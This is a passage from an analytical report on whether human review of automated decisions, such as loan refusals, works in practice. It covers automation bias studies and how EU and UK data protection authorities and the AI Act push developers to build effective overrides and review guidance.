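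AI advice can sway reviewers slightly even when their rate of agreement with it is low. A shift of a few percentage points is hard to notice in any one decision, but if it always runs in the same direction, it adds up over thousands of applicants. Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that they observed algorithm aversion rather than automation bias, and the EU Policy Lab (2024) said in an early summary that overseers "largely ignored AI advice". Aversion is consistent with the 55%, but it does not explain why the generic AI's bias still affected decisions, since a reviewer who ignored the advice would have blocked the bias too.

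The difference from the 90% in the CV experiment probably has much to do with the tasks. Wilson and colleagues made their candidates equally qualified, but the applicants in the Commission's study differed in income, education and interview score, and the professionals had firm opinions about these factors. The professionals also had only a few euros at stake and never met an applicant, so neither percentage is a good guide to what happens in a real bank.

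Professionals who said they had relied on the AI were no more likely to have followed it than the others, which should worry any authority that investigates by interview. Gaudeul and colleagues infer that people have little insight into their own decisions, though some may also have given the answer they thought the researchers wanted.

### Loss of vigilance when errors are rare

*Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge on industrial plants and their control rooms, describes the underlying paradox. Engineers automate a task because they consider people unreliable, then leave a person to watch the machine and take over when it fails. That person has to do whatever the engineers could not automate, which is often the hardest part, with skills that have faded through lack of use.

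People are also bad at sustained monitoring. Bainbridge cited research showing that even a motivated person cannot effectively watch a display for more than about half an hour when very little happens on it. Automation that works well is therefore harder to supervise, because the operator gets less practice and has less reason to pay attention.

Unlike a plant operator, a loan officer can usually put a difficult file aside and return to it, but he faces the same monotony. If the model errs in one file out of 200 and he reads 40 a day, he gets a file with an error about once a week. If he misses the error, he will probably never find out, because the applicant borrows elsewhere or goes without. Professionals in the Commission's study complained of this lack of feedback. After some months, the officer could reasonably conclude that careful checking is a waste of time.

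In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua tested the idea on recruiters. Those who worked with a lower-quality AI learned to interact with it better and improved their performance, with most of the effect coming from the more experienced recruiters. Dell'Acqua concludes that getting the best from people and AI together may sometimes require a worse AI. The result suggests that experienced reviewers stay more alert when they expect to find errors. A bank could hardly defend a deliberately worse credit model, since its extra mistakes would harm applicants, but it might create that expectation with seeded cases.

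Errors were much more common in the medical experiments than they usually are in working systems. Twelve of forty suggestions were wrong in the radiologists' main test, and three of six in the Pakistani trial. If people pay less attention when errors are rare, reviewers in everyday work may catch an even smaller share of errors than the participants in these experiments did.

### Pressure from the employer

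A reviewer may notice an error and still let it pass. The EDPS's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) explains that operators may hesitate to override a system because they fear the consequences if its recommendation turns out to have been correct. The loan officer can be blamed if he reverses a refusal and the borrower defaults, but the bank will hardly ever notice if he confirms a wrong refusal.

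Sometimes the employer's wishes are more explicit. The AP describes an intermediary that assesses claims for insurers and instructs both its assessors and the algorithm's designers not to decide in the policyholder's favour too often. The assessors and the algorithm then share a bias, so a second look by an assessor is unlikely to help the policyholder.

Gaudeul and colleagues interviewed 13 of the professionals in their study about how they thought about such conflicts. The interviewees generally put their employer's perspective ahead of their own view of fairness, and some would accept a discriminatory recommendation if it matched company strategy. One said, "A bank is there to make money, not to help people." They also wanted clearer guidance on when to override. Thirteen volunteers can't represent a profession, but their answers show why training about automation bias may not solve the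 problem. A reviewer who believes his job is to carry out company policy is not making a cognitive mistake when he follows a system that applies it.

Financial incentives can also lead reviewers to rely too much on automated decisions. *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025) identifies the usual incentives in human-AI work as a cause of over-reliance. In its experiment with 180 participants, a different incentive scheme significantly reduced the problem. So at least part of what looks like a cognitive weakness depends on what an organisation rewards.

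### Poland's employment offices

Between 2014 and 2019, Polish employment offices used software to sort unemployed people into three profiles, which determined what help they could receive. A clerk asked each person a series of questions and entered the answers, and the software calculated the profile. People in the third profile, whom the system placed furthest from the labour market, could receive the least help.

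Polish clerks could change the profiles that an automated system assigned to unemployed people, but *Profiling the Unemployed in Poland* (2015) found that they changed fewer than one in a hundred. Niklas, Sztandar-Sztanderska and Szymielewicz wrote the study for the Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital rights organisation. Niklas has put the low rate down to lack of time, fear of repercussions from superiors and a belief that the process was objective.

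Nobody could check the profiles against known correct answers, so the low rate alone does not prove that clerks let errors through. The count also leaves out informal workarounds, such as clerks nudging people towards answers that produce a better profile. But the reasons Niklas gives for the low rate do not include clerks examining the profiles and finding them correct. Two of the reasons, time and fear, come from the workplace, and better software alone would not have removed them.

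The AP cites a later study of these clerks to support the idea that a person can protect people from machine errors and "digital rigidity". The clerks' power to change a profile did offer that protection in principle, but the government abandoned profiling in 2019 because Poland's Constitutional Tribunal had ruled the year before that rules of this kind belonged in a statute, not a ministerial regulation.

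### Does requiring human oversight make things worse?

The scholar Ben Green goes further in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), arguing from failures like these that people are mostly unable to provide the oversight such policies require. A requirement that does not work can then do harm by making a flawed system look acceptable. An agency that could never justify basing decisions on a dubious risk score alone may still adopt the score by promising that an official will make the final decision.

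Green adds that the requirement shifts blame for bad decisions from the managers who bought the system and the company that built it to the official who approved the decision. He would require agencies to show, before they adopt a system, that using an algorithm is appropriate and that the proposed oversight works. The public could then review the plan and reject it.

European authorities share some of these worries. The EDPS warns that a human's presence should not become a way to deflect accountability for a system's decisions. The AP cautions against "tunnel vision", in which an organisation perfects its human intervention and overlooks that the decision itself is unethical. Gaudeul and colleagues cite research suggesting that people do not necessarily feel guilty when they follow a biased algorithm, because they hold the authority that directs them responsible. This makes the blame problem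 worse, since the organisation can blame a reviewer who does not feel responsible for the decision.

Defenders of human oversight reply that it is meant to supplement sound design, not replace it. The law as written supports them. The AI Act requires developers of high-risk systems to examine their data for bias as well as to make oversight possible, and the GDPR requires controllers to build in data protection from the start. Levitina (2024), in *Humans in automated decision-making under the GDPR and AI Act*, accepts that human oversight can fail and may even leave people worse off. She would keep it but require controllers to assess continuously how well it works, including the competence and conduct of the reviewers.

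The reply is convincing for errors that no designer could foresee. Even with a better model, somebody has to notice the misplaced comma or hear about the applicant's new job. The Commission's experiment also supports the emphasis on design, since the fair AI reduced gender bias, while human review did not neutralise the generic AI's bias.

The argument that human oversight supplements other protections works less well against the charge that oversight legitimises bad systems. If a bank officer's review passes as meaningful, the bank's decisions fall outside Article 22 of the GDPR and its safeguards, even if the bank has never measured whether the officer catches errors. The AI Act's design duties also do not yet apply to credit scoring, so some of the protections that oversight is supposed to supplement are not compulsory.

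The GDPR holds the controller responsible no matter who confirmed the decision. This protects the applicant's claim against the bank, but it does not stop the bank from disciplining an officer it gave only ten seconds to review each file.

The EDPS suggests that where operators rely heavily on a system's recommendations, the organisation should presume that the system is deciding on its own and apply effective oversight accordingly. This would remove much of the incentive to install a weak reviewer, but an authority could not enforce the presumption as it stands because the document expressly offers no legal interpretation. Green goes further and demands evidence in advance. A bank could still keep its loan officer, for example, but it would have to show that he catches wrong refusals before counting him as a safeguard.

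## What legal hold do data protection authorities have over AI developers?

The bank in the loan example can give its officer more time, but it may not be able to change the scoring software it bought. If the software sends each refusal within seconds and has no field for replacing the outcome, only the developer can fix that. Most of the GDPR's duties fall on the controller, which here is the bank, so an authority that wants the software changed often has to act through the bank.

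The authority's direct hold on the developer depends on how the developer supplies its product. A vendor that runs the scoring on its own servers handles applicants' data on the bank's behalf, which makes it a "processor" with some duties of its own under the GDPR. If the vendor instead sells a program that the bank installs on its own machines, and never handles applicants' data, it is neither controller nor processor for the bank's lending, and the authority has no GDPR power over it there. This gap largely disappears if the bank's own engineers wrote the software, because the bank is then both controller and developer.

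### Design duties and supplier contracts

*Data protection by design and by default* (Rijo, 2026) describes Article 25 of the GDPR as a duty to build safeguards into the processing and to limit default settings to the data that each purpose needs. The duty applies both when the controller chooses its means of processing and while it uses them, and the safeguards must protect people's rights, including those in Article 22. A bank that buys software whose refusals nobody can change may therefore have failed in its duty when it chose the product. Authorities enforce the article, and breaches of it accounted for €240 million of a fine on Meta in December 2024.

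The article lets controllers take cost and the state of the art into account. A bank could argue that no supplier offered a working override, or that adding one would have cost too much. That argument weakens for every bank once one vendor sells the feature at a reasonable price.

Article 25 doesn't mention developers. Recital 78, in the GDPR's preamble, says only that producers "should be encouraged" to consider data protection when they design products, and to make sure that controllers can meet their obligations. A recital helps to interpret the law but creates no duty, so an authority can't fine a vendor for ignoring it. The recital also says that public tenders should consider data protection by design. An authority can cite this while a benefits office is still choosing a supplier for a system.

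Article 28 applies to vendors that act as processors. A bank may use only processors that offer sufficient guarantees of compliance. Their contract must require the processor to help the bank respond to people who exercise their rights, help with the DPIA, supply the information needed to demonstrate compliance, and allow audits. An authority can also demand information directly from the processor, order it to comply, and fine it up to €10 million or 2% of its worldwide turnover for breaching these duties.

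However, the processor has to help with people's rights only "insofar as this is possible", so a vendor could reply that its product has no way to reopen a case. The bank might then have chosen an unsuitable processor, but it would be hard to show that the vendor had promised to develop a new feature.

This may change with the Digital Omnibus, the package of amendments now before the EU's legislators. A May 2026 draft from the Council of the EU would extend Article 25 to processors, but only as far as it relates to their own GDPR obligations. The draft's preamble says that processors should apply data protection by design to the services they offer, while the controller remains responsible for the purposes and means of the processing. If this became law, an authority could question a hosting vendor directly about its design, though the vendor might still answer that human intervention is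 the bank's obligation. Article 25 would still not cover sellers of software that customers install themselves.

### Impact assessments and prior consultation

A bank that scores loan applicants has to carry out a DPIA under Article 35 before it starts. As Lazcoz and de Hert point out, Article 35 leaves out the word "solely", so the bank still has this duty if it adds a loan officer, even though doing so can take the decision outside Article 22. The assessment must describe the processing, judge whether it is necessary and proportionate, and set out the risks and the measures to address them.

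A bank can't carry out a proper data protection impact assessment (DPIA) without information from the developer. It needs to know for which groups the score is least accurate, whether the software can hold back a refusal, and what the officer sees on the screen. If the authority asks for these details in the DPIA, the bank has a reason to get them from the developer before signing the contract. But the GDPR does not require the bank to publish its assessment, so a vague one may go unnoticed until the authority requests it.

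If the DPIA shows a high risk that the bank can't sufficiently reduce, Article 36 requires the bank to consult the authority before it begins processing the data. If the authority thinks the plan would break the law, it has eight weeks to give written advice, which it can extend by six weeks for complex cases. It can also use its other powers, including a ban. The consultation is a good time to ask for a design change, since no applicant depends on the system yet and the bank may still be negotiating with the vendor.

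The weakness is that the bank itself judges whether it has to consult the authority. If it lists its loan officer as a safeguard and concludes that the remaining risk is low, the authority may never hear of the plan. In experiments, reviewers often miss errors, so an authority has good grounds to question that conclusion. It could announce that it will count human review as reducing risk only if the controller has evidence that the review works.

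The Council's May draft would replace the national lists of processing that requires a DPIA with a single EU list. The EDPB would also write a common template and method for the assessments. If the template included a question about whether anyone had tested the override, controllers across the EU would have to put that question to their suppliers. But a national authority could no longer add a type of processing to its own list, so it would have less freedom to act first. Under the draft's preamble, national guidance should also be consistent with the EDPB's where both cover the same subject.

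### Certification and sandboxes

Certification and sandboxes let authorities influence developers that volunteer. Under Article 42 of the GDPR, an accredited body or an authority can certify for up to three years that processing operations meet approved criteria, which could include a tested override. A vendor that hosts scoring software could use the certificate to win customers, because the GDPR lets a bank cite it as evidence that the vendor offers sufficient guarantees. Certification suits installed software less well, because it covers the processing of data, not the program itself. Certification doesn't reduce anyone's legal responsibility, so an authority can still act against a certified system that fails in use.

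In a regulatory sandbox, a developer works on a system under an authority's supervision, usually for a limited period. The British and Norwegian data protection authorities have run their own sandboxes. The EU's AI Act requires member states to provide sandboxes for AI and to involve the data protection authority when a project uses personal data. A sandbox lets the authority talk directly to the engineers while they can still change the design. But each project takes staff time, and developers with the worst products have little reason to apply.

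### When the developer is a controller

A developer that trains a model on personal data for its own purposes is the controller for that training. A vendor that takes applicants' data from its customers to improve its product is also a controller for that use, because a processor becomes one when it decides for itself why and how to use data. The authority can use its full powers against either developer, including ordering it to stop.

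Those powers concern training, but a lawfully trained model can still come with a screen that only lets the officer click "confirm". The developer has duties under Article 22 only if it makes the decision about the applicant itself. Under the SCHUFA ruling, a credit agency can count as doing so, but the ruling doesn't clearly reach a vendor that only supplies the software.

### How an order for an override reaches an engineer

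Suppose an authority finds that the bank's officers can read a refusal before it goes out but can't replace it. To change it, they have to email the IT department, which takes nine days, and by then the applicant has received the letter. The authority orders the bank to let officers replace a refusal before it takes effect, and to show within four months that they can.

The bank uses a vendor's hosted software, so its lawyers start with the contract, which contains the assistance clause that Article 28 requires. The vendor says the clause covers only existing functions and quotes a price for adding an override. Since the contract is up for renewal, the bank makes the override a condition of renewal and ties part of the payment to an acceptance test, in which an officer must reverse a refusal in a realistic case.

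At the vendor, a product manager turns the new clause into a task for an engineer. If the manager writes only "add override button", the engineer might add one that changes the decision shown on the screen but leaves the refusal letter in the queue. A better description would specify that the letter does not go out, the bank's other systems receive the new decision, and the software records who made the change. The authority isn't present for any of this, so it should describe the intended result in the order itself.

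A vendor may also refuse to make the change, particularly for a small customer. The bank could add a step outside the vendor's software, so that no letter is sent until an officer releases it, or find another supplier. If it can do neither in time, the authority can prohibit the automated refusals until the bank complies. The bank bears the immediate cost, but the vendor risks losing a customer. Vendors are more likely to build the override if several banks need it, because they can spread the cost among them. Authorities can encourage this by coordinating their demands or publishing their orders.

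### What the AI Act adds

The AI Act puts duties on developers even if they never handle an applicant's data. Article 14 requires the developer (the "provider") to design a high-risk system so that people can effectively oversee it in use. The developer must build oversight measures into the system where technically feasible, and can also specify measures for the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, to put in place. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, remain aware of automation bias, interpret the system's output correctly, and disregard, override or reverse that output. High-risk uses include scoring people's creditworthiness, selecting job applicants and assessing claims for public benefits.

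Article 26 sets out the deployer's duties. The bank must follow the developer's instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Lazcoz and de Hert noted that the 2021 draft mentioned competence, training and authority only in a recital, with no matching duty for deployers, but the adopted Act includes that duty. It also requires deployers to use the developer's information about the system, including its oversight measures, when they carry out a DPIA. This would help a bank whose vendor is unwilling to explain how its product works.

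The EU AI Act regulates system design much more directly than the GDPR does, but complying with it doesn't prove that human oversight works. Article 14 requires that a loan officer be able to override a score, without specifying how many wrong scores officers should catch. Developers of credit-scoring systems normally assess their own compliance, so no outside body has to test the override before the product goes on sale. An enforcer would have to rely on the word "effectively" in Article 14 to argue that an override nobody uses is a design fault.

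National market surveillance authorities, rather than data protection authorities, will generally enforce the AI Act's rules on high-risk systems. They work much like product safety regulators and can have a non-compliant system withdrawn from the market. For a bank's lending systems, the Act normally gives this job to the financial supervisor. In areas such as law enforcement and migration, it goes to the data protection authority or a similarly independent body, and the EDPS supervises the EU's own institutions. Governments can also choose the data protection authority for other fields.

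Even without that role, Article 77 gives data protection authorities access to documentation created under the Act when they need it for their own work. If the documents are not enough, the authorities can ask the market surveillance authority to organise a technical test. In the loan case, the data protection authority could use the developer's instructions as evidence against the bank and ask the financial supervisor to deal with the software. The second step depends on the two authorities cooperating, and the financial supervisor may have other priorities.

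The 2026 amendments to the Act clarify how the authorities divide their powers, according to *Digital Omnibus Package on Artificial Intelligence adopted*, a notice from Slovenia's communications regulator, AKOS. They also expand the enforcement role of the AI Office, which is part of the European Commission (Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026)).

The amendments entered into force on 27 July 2026, as National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports. They postponed the duties for high-risk systems in employment, credit assessment and similar fields from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as machinery, the duties apply from 2 August 2028.

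Some systems will stay exempt for longer. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains that if a developer has lawfully put one unit of a model on the market before the relevant date, it can keep selling that model without additional obligations unless the design changes significantly. A vendor therefore has a reason to release its scoring software before December 2027 and then avoid changing it. It might even refuse to add a better override, in case the change counts as significant and the whole Act begins to apply. The GDPR has no such exemption, so a data protection authority can still demand the override from the bank.

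### Reform in the United Kingdom

The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 in British law with Articles 22A to 22D, which have applied since February 2026. Article 22A treats a decision as solely automated if it involves "no meaningful human involvement". Article 22B keeps tight limits on decisions that use sensitive data, such as health data. For most other significant decisions, the controller no longer needs one of the old exceptions but must provide the safeguards in Article 22C, which include information about the decision, a chance to make representations, human intervention on request, and a way to contest the outcome.

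Supporters can fairly say that the old rule gave a bank that didn't qualify for an exception a reason to add a human reviewer in name only. Article 22C also applies when a statute authorises the decision, whereas the GDPR leaves the safeguards in such cases to that statute. But an applicant who was once protected by default now has to notice the problem and complain.

After the change, the ICO can seldom object to a bank automating its refusals, so it mainly has to demand that the safeguards work. These still have to be designed into the software, because a reviewer can't reopen a case if the system has deleted the data or offers no way to change the result. Articles 25 and 28 remain in force, but Britain has no equivalent of the AI Act that would put the duty on the developer.

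Article 22D lets a minister decide by regulation what counts as meaningful human involvement and what does not, and set further requirements for the safeguards. A minister could use this to make detailed design requirements binding, or to accept a weak form of review that the ICO would reject. The 2025 Act also gives the ICO new powers to make a controller or processor commission an expert report and to require people to attend interviews. If a vendor hosts scoring software, for example, the ICO could call in the engineer who built the override.

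### The proposal to amend Article 22

The European Commission's proposal of November 2025 would have replaced the wording of a right with a statement that solely automated decisions are allowed only under the existing conditions. It would also have let a controller rely on the contract exception "regardless of whether" a human could have made the decision.

The argument for the Commission's change is legal certainty, since businesses want to know in advance that they may automate. A person could in theory make almost any lending decision, so the contract exception covers very little if "necessary" is read strictly. AK Europa (2026), the Brussels office of the Austrian Chamber of Labour, objects that the Commission is abandoning a general ban to make automated decisions easier. EDRi (2026) also criticises the shift away from a prohibition with limited exceptions.

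The Council's May draft again phrased the provision as a right and kept human intervention among the safeguards for decisions based on contract or consent. Its preamble still supported the broader contract exception. Some governments thought the Council had undone too much of the overall reform. Denmark complained that "there is not much simplification left", according to the Council of the EU's *Comments on the Presidency revised compromise text* (2026).

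The proposal is not yet law. *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (Rudl, 2026) reports that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the position the Council adopted in October, and that Parliament expects to settle its own position in February 2027. Two parliamentary committees published a joint draft in June. It largely keeps the safeguards for automated decisions from an earlier committee text, according to MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026).

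The broader contract exception would affect authorities more than the choice between a right and a conditional permission. They could no longer object that a bank with loan officers does not need full automation, so they would have to concentrate, like the ICO, on whether human review works when people request it.

### Human intervention as part of accountability

Lazcoz and de Hert would have authorities start instead from the origins of the rule in the early 1990s, when the Commission worried that a decision-maker might give too much weight to apparently objective software and abdicate responsibility. They see a danger that the applicant loses influence over a decision about her and that the bank loses control of its own decisions.

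A right to human intervention addresses the applicant's loss of influence, while Lazcoz and de Hert rely on accountability to address the bank's loss of control. The bank must process data lawfully, fairly and accurately, and be able to demonstrate this. They consider human intervention meaningful when the bank can show that its reviewers help make the processing lawful, fair and accurate.

Guido Noto La Diega, another legal scholar, thinks one can only judge case by case whether human intervention is meaningful. Lazcoz and de Hert disagree, because a single decision can't reveal automation bias. An officer who confirms one refusal may have checked it carefully or not at all. To find out which, somebody has to look at many decisions and at the incentives and disincentives the officers face. An organisation can establish its reviewers' formal authority once, but it has to keep checking how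 they behave. Lazcoz and de Hert would do this through the data protection impact assessment (DPIA), which would be updated throughout the system's life.

Data protection impact assessments (DPIAs) are mostly self-assessments. The GDPR requires controllers to seek the views of affected people only "where appropriate", and to review the assessment only "where necessary". A bank could choose an easy test, pass it and file the result. Accountability also gives a refused applicant little that she can use herself. The bank's officers may perform well on average and still have approved her refusal without reading it. Good statistics would not correct her case, so she needs the individual right to human intervention, even if the authority learns more from the statistics.

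Accountability does seem the stronger basis for reaching developers, though. Lazcoz and de Hert expect authorities to be important in getting engineers and manufacturers to invent new technical and organisational ways for people to intervene, but they don't explain how. Authorities could use the duty to demonstrate compliance. If an authority asks the bank how often its officers correct a wrong score, the bank needs software that records each override and lets it insert test cases, and it will have to ask the vendor for both.

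## How do authorities turn the law into guidance that engineers can use?

To build "meaningful" human intervention into a system, engineers need to know what a reviewer must be able to see and do, and how someone will later check the intervention. Authorities can explain this in guidance, which takes less effort than an investigation and reaches organisations that nobody has complained about. The EDPS, the AP and the ICO have all worked on such guidance in recent years, but none wrote mainly for engineers.

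### From a workshop to a checklist

In September 2024, the EDPS and Karlstad University held an Internet Privacy Engineering Network (IPEN) event on human oversight. The network brings together engineers and privacy specialists. Two scholars, Ben Green and Ben Wagner, took part. Green had argued two years earlier that people mostly can't provide such oversight. According to a footnote in the AP's draft guidance, the two discussed how reviewers can be blamed for an organisation's choice to use an algorithm, or for the algorithm's poor design.

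A year later, the EDPS built on the event in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making*, a report in its TechDispatch series. The EDPS wrote it for developers and the organisations that use their systems, and stated that it was not offering a legal interpretation. Much of the report explains why common assumptions about oversight are wrong, including the assumption that reviewers have the authority to decide. As a counterexample, the EDPS cites the exam regulator Ofqual, which used an algorithm to adjust school grades in 2020. About 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted, and Ofqual's external advisory group had no power to change how the regulator applied the algorithm.

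This shows an engineer what can go wrong, but not what to build. In May 2026, the EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* turned the analysis into about 40 tick-box items. Three deal with the reviewers' authority. The organisation should have documented the reviewers' tasks, the task description should mention overriding the system, and reviewers who suspect a systemic fault should be able to halt the whole system without fear of reprisal. An engineer could build the halt function, a manager could write the task description, and an auditor could check both.

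The checklist is more specific than the report but has a much smaller audience. It is a self-assessment tool for the EU's own institutions, which the EDPS supervises. A bank or its vendor may use it, but the EDPS has no power over either. The EDPS states that even for the institutions, the checklist is not a formal compliance test, so ticking every box is neither necessary nor sufficient for complying with the law.

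The EDPS also says that a system's design is deficient if the system often needs human correction to work properly or avoid harm, and that nobody should put such a system into use until the risks are under control.

### What the consultation changed in the Netherlands

The AP published its draft in March 2025 and took comments until 6 April. It had drawn on WP251, academic research, a few court decisions and its own staff's experience, and had discussed the text with other European authorities. The AP mainly wanted practical knowledge from the public, such as what helps or hinders reviewers in their work.

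The draft is addressed to controllers, data protection officers (who monitor compliance from inside an organisation), the staff who design the intervention, and the reviewers. It explains each topic and lists questions about it, often with a short example. On the interface, for instance, the AP asks whether reviewers can correct data and whether design elements could affect their neutrality. A designer could use these questions to plan a screen, but would have to decide alone what counts as a good answer.

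Public bodies, companies, trade associations, foundations and academics responded to the consultation. The AP summarised their comments that May in *Consultatie Betekenisvolle Menselijke Tussenkomst* (2025). Several wanted more legal explanation, particularly of what a "decision" is and when it affects someone significantly. Some asked about review on request, which the draft mostly didn't cover. Others proposed features, such as a way for reviewers to record that they disagree with the algorithm. Some thought meaningful intervention was impossible if nobody could explain the data and the algorithm in terms people understand.

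In its published response to the AP, the non-profit Center for AI and Digital Policy said that human intervention must be "active, informed, empowered, and accountable" and supported by organisational and technical measures.

The AP published the final version on 23 July 2025 and kept the four headings and the format of examples and questions. It appears to have added AI literacy, meaning the skills and knowledge to use AI systems sensibly, which several respondents had asked for. The March draft had discussed reviewers' competence without using the term. Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention*, a short summary of the final text, lists AI literacy among the requirements for reviewers.

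The AP did not settle the main legal questions after the consultation. It said in its July announcement that the guidance does not explain what counts as a decision or a significant effect. It still described the guidance as covering review before the decision. The AP promised further work on significant effects and on what organisations must tell the people affected.

On 21 April 2026, the Dutch data protection authority (AP) published draft guidelines on the right to an explanation (Bodewits, Flamant and Baltus, 2026, *What Dutch AI Decision-Making Guidance Means For Cos*). According to Hogan Lovells' *Dutch DPA draft guidelines on the right to explanation in ADM*, the AP wants explanations to help people check the data and use their rights to human intervention and to challenge the decision. Developers of loan software therefore have to make it produce reasons that the applicant can use,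 as well as reasons for the loan officer.

Respondents had also asked about the document's legal status. The AP calls the final version practical help for organisations, and it creates no duties beyond those in the GDPR. But the AP also enforces Article 22, so a bank that ignores the guidance risks having to answer the same questions in an investigation. Digital Policy Alert uses firmer terms than the AP, describing the guidance as "mandating" clear interfaces and "requiring" manageable workloads, and a cautious company might well read it that way too.

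### The ICO's draft and its impact assessment

The ICO (2026) wrote its draft guidance for data protection officers, compliance staff and technical leads who oversee the use or purchase of automated systems. These people can tell engineers what to build or refuse to buy their systems. The ICO also expects suppliers to read the guidance and, where necessary, change their processes and customer contracts.

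The ICO considered four options in the impact assessment that accompanied the draft, *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026). The most ambitious would have helped engineers most. Under that option, the ICO would have described the stages of automation in detail and explained which of them involve people meaningfully. It would also have commissioned a review of technical and organisational measures that could help organisations comply, including services from outside suppliers.

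The ICO instead chose to clarify the main legal concepts. Both options received the top rating on four of five criteria, but the ambitious one got the lowest rating for feasibility. The ICO thought it would take too much time and money, and that small organisations might struggle with technical recommendations. The second concern is reasonable for a shop with five employees, but less so for vendors that write software for thousands of customers.

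The ICO estimates that reading the guidance costs an organisation £111. This assumes that a manager whose time costs £35 an hour would take three hours and ten minutes to read its 14,184 words. The ICO calls the estimate a lower bound because several teams in a large company will need to read the guidance. It has not estimated the cost of changing software, and it attributes most implementation costs to the law rather than the guidance.

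The ICO expects the benefits of its guidance to outweigh the costs, but offers little quantitative evidence. The main saving it lists for businesses is £4.7 million a year in legal fees, which a footnote attributes to the 2025 Act rather than the guidance. The ICO thinks 44,000 businesses use automated decisions, and having one person at each read the guidance once would alone cost about £4.9 million.

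The figure of 44,000 comes from a government survey in which 1% of businesses handling digital personal data, and 10% of the large ones, said they had used automated decision-making in 2024. The ICO also cites a Bank of England survey in which 75% of financial firms used AI. Of the AI applications in use, 55% involved automated decisions, but only 2% were fully autonomous.

The low overall figure partly reflects how businesses describe their systems. Many call them "decision support", and the ICO infers that people remain involved in many of these systems. But the ICO also found that most of the employers it studied underestimated how much their recruitment tools decided, so the true share is probably higher than 1%.

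Estimates for the public sector and for developers are also rough. By November 2025, the government's register listed more than 100 algorithmic tools that significantly influence public decisions or deal directly with the public. An independent count by the Public Law Project, a legal charity, found at least 55 automated tools in use, ten of which had legal or similarly significant effects on people. Nobody has a reliable count of developers, so the ICO uses a stand-in, the 1,684 British AI companies that report working on "autonomous and agent systems".

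The guidance creates no new legal duties, and the ICO treats it as interim until the statutory code of practice is issued. The ICO closed its consultation on the guidance on 29 May 2026, with the final version to follow. The code had still not been issued when Privacy Laws & Business' *UK Report November 2026* (2026) carried an article on what to expect from it. The code will carry more weight than the guidance because courts and the regulator must take a statutory code into account where it is relevant, although departing from it does not in itself make an organisation liable.

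### Enough time for review

All three authorities want reviewers to examine cases properly, which takes time. They differ in how far they turn this aim into guidance that an engineer or manager can act on.

| Document | What it contains on time | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| EDPS report, 2025 | People can step in only if they have "sufficient time to react" | How much time is sufficient |
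| AP draft, 2025 | Less time makes intervention less meaningful; questions about time per case, cases per day and daily minimums | Which answers are good enough |
| ICO drafts, 2026 | Intervention should come before the decision applies | How long a review should take |
| EDPS checklist, 2026 | A maximum workload per shift, no other tasks during oversight, and breaks after demanding decisions | How high the maximum may be |

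The report sets out a broad principle. The AP's questions are more specific and would help a bank discover a problem, such as requiring its loan officers to close at least 80 files a day. The checklist comes closest to a specification, because a programmer can make the software stop assigning files once an officer reaches the maximum.

The bank still has to choose the maximum. The AP's draft is more useful for this than the checklist, because it suggests running through the process several times with reviewers, using artificial data if necessary, to estimate how long they need. Suppose each officer needs twelve minutes for a typical loan file and has six hours a day for reviews. The maximum would then be 30 files per officer a day, and lower on days with many complicated cases. Neither document contains this calculation, but together they give a bank most of what it needs to do it.

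### Why the authorities avoid fixed numbers

The AP reasons that no single length of review suits every decision. A decision with minor consequences may need less time than one that causes someone to lose their home. The EDPS wants oversight to be proportionate to the risk, with stricter procedures where people could suffer serious harm. The ICO wants rules that do not depend on a particular technology, so they still fit new uses.

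There are good reasons not to set one minimum review time for everyone. A legal minimum of five minutes would waste time on obvious cases and be far too short for a complicated benefits claim. It could also become the normal length of a review. An officer could meet the minimum by opening a file, waiting five minutes and clicking "confirm".

But a weak arrangement can pass a checklist that sets no numbers. An officer who spends ten seconds on each file gets through 2,880 in an eight-hour shift. A bank could declare that its maximum workload and satisfy the item on workload, although ten seconds per file is hardly the "realistic" timeframe that the checklist also mentions. An authority could solve this without a universal number by asking every controller to set its own maximum and show the test that supports it.

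The checklist contains one number, a 10% sample of decision logs for auditing. The EDPS gives it only as an example, but an institution with no better basis for choosing a number may adopt it. For a small system, a 10% sample could contain too few decisions to reveal a pattern.

### Doubts about fit and formality

Some organisations that answered the AP's consultation doubted that they could act on the advice. They asked whether they were entitled to set requirements for outside developers, or had to accept design choices that could limit human intervention. In its draft, the AP asks whether reviewers helped design the interface. If a bank bought finished software, the answer is often no, and giving that answer does not by itself improve the interface.

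Neither the March draft nor the EDPS checklist contains model contract terms or a technical specification that a buyer could hand to a vendor. This is a serious gap for organisations that don't write their own software. An authority could fill it with a short annex that buyers could copy into their tenders. The annex could require, for example, that when a reviewer overrides a refusal, the system also stops the refusal letter.

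Respondents also said that public and private organisations can have different legal obligations, which may affect how human intervention should work. For example, a benefits office may have to give formal reasons for every decision, while a delivery platform follows its contracts and employment law. General questions can cover both, but the office's engineers would still have to work out which records are needed to give those reasons.

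People may also fill in the forms and change nothing. The EDPS seems aware of this risk, since one part of the checklist is about treating oversight as a safeguard and not a formality. Its boxes cover performance measures (such as the error detection rate and the frequency of overrides), regular reports to management, and training for senior managers. An institution can tick all of them even if its reviewers miss nearly every error, because the boxes record that it measures performance, not how good it is.

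The AP presents its questions as a tool, not a checklist, because not all of them apply to every process. Open questions make people think harder, but they also allow vague answers. A manager could confidently answer "yes" to "Do assessors feel free to criticize the algorithm?" without ever having asked them. The EDPS format is easier for engineers to use, and it would be harder to abuse if each box required evidence, such as the latest error detection rate and the number of test cases behind it.

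A good form would still leave open who is responsible when the system fails. Respondents warned the AP that individual reviewers are blamed for errors that often come from wider choices in the organisation. Involving a reviewer can then make a system look legitimate while leaving nobody clearly answerable for it. Green and Wagner had raised a similar problem at the IPEN event. The EDPS responded with items on finding the root causes of failures, so that an organisation examines the system as well as the reviewer.

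### Has guidance changed any products?

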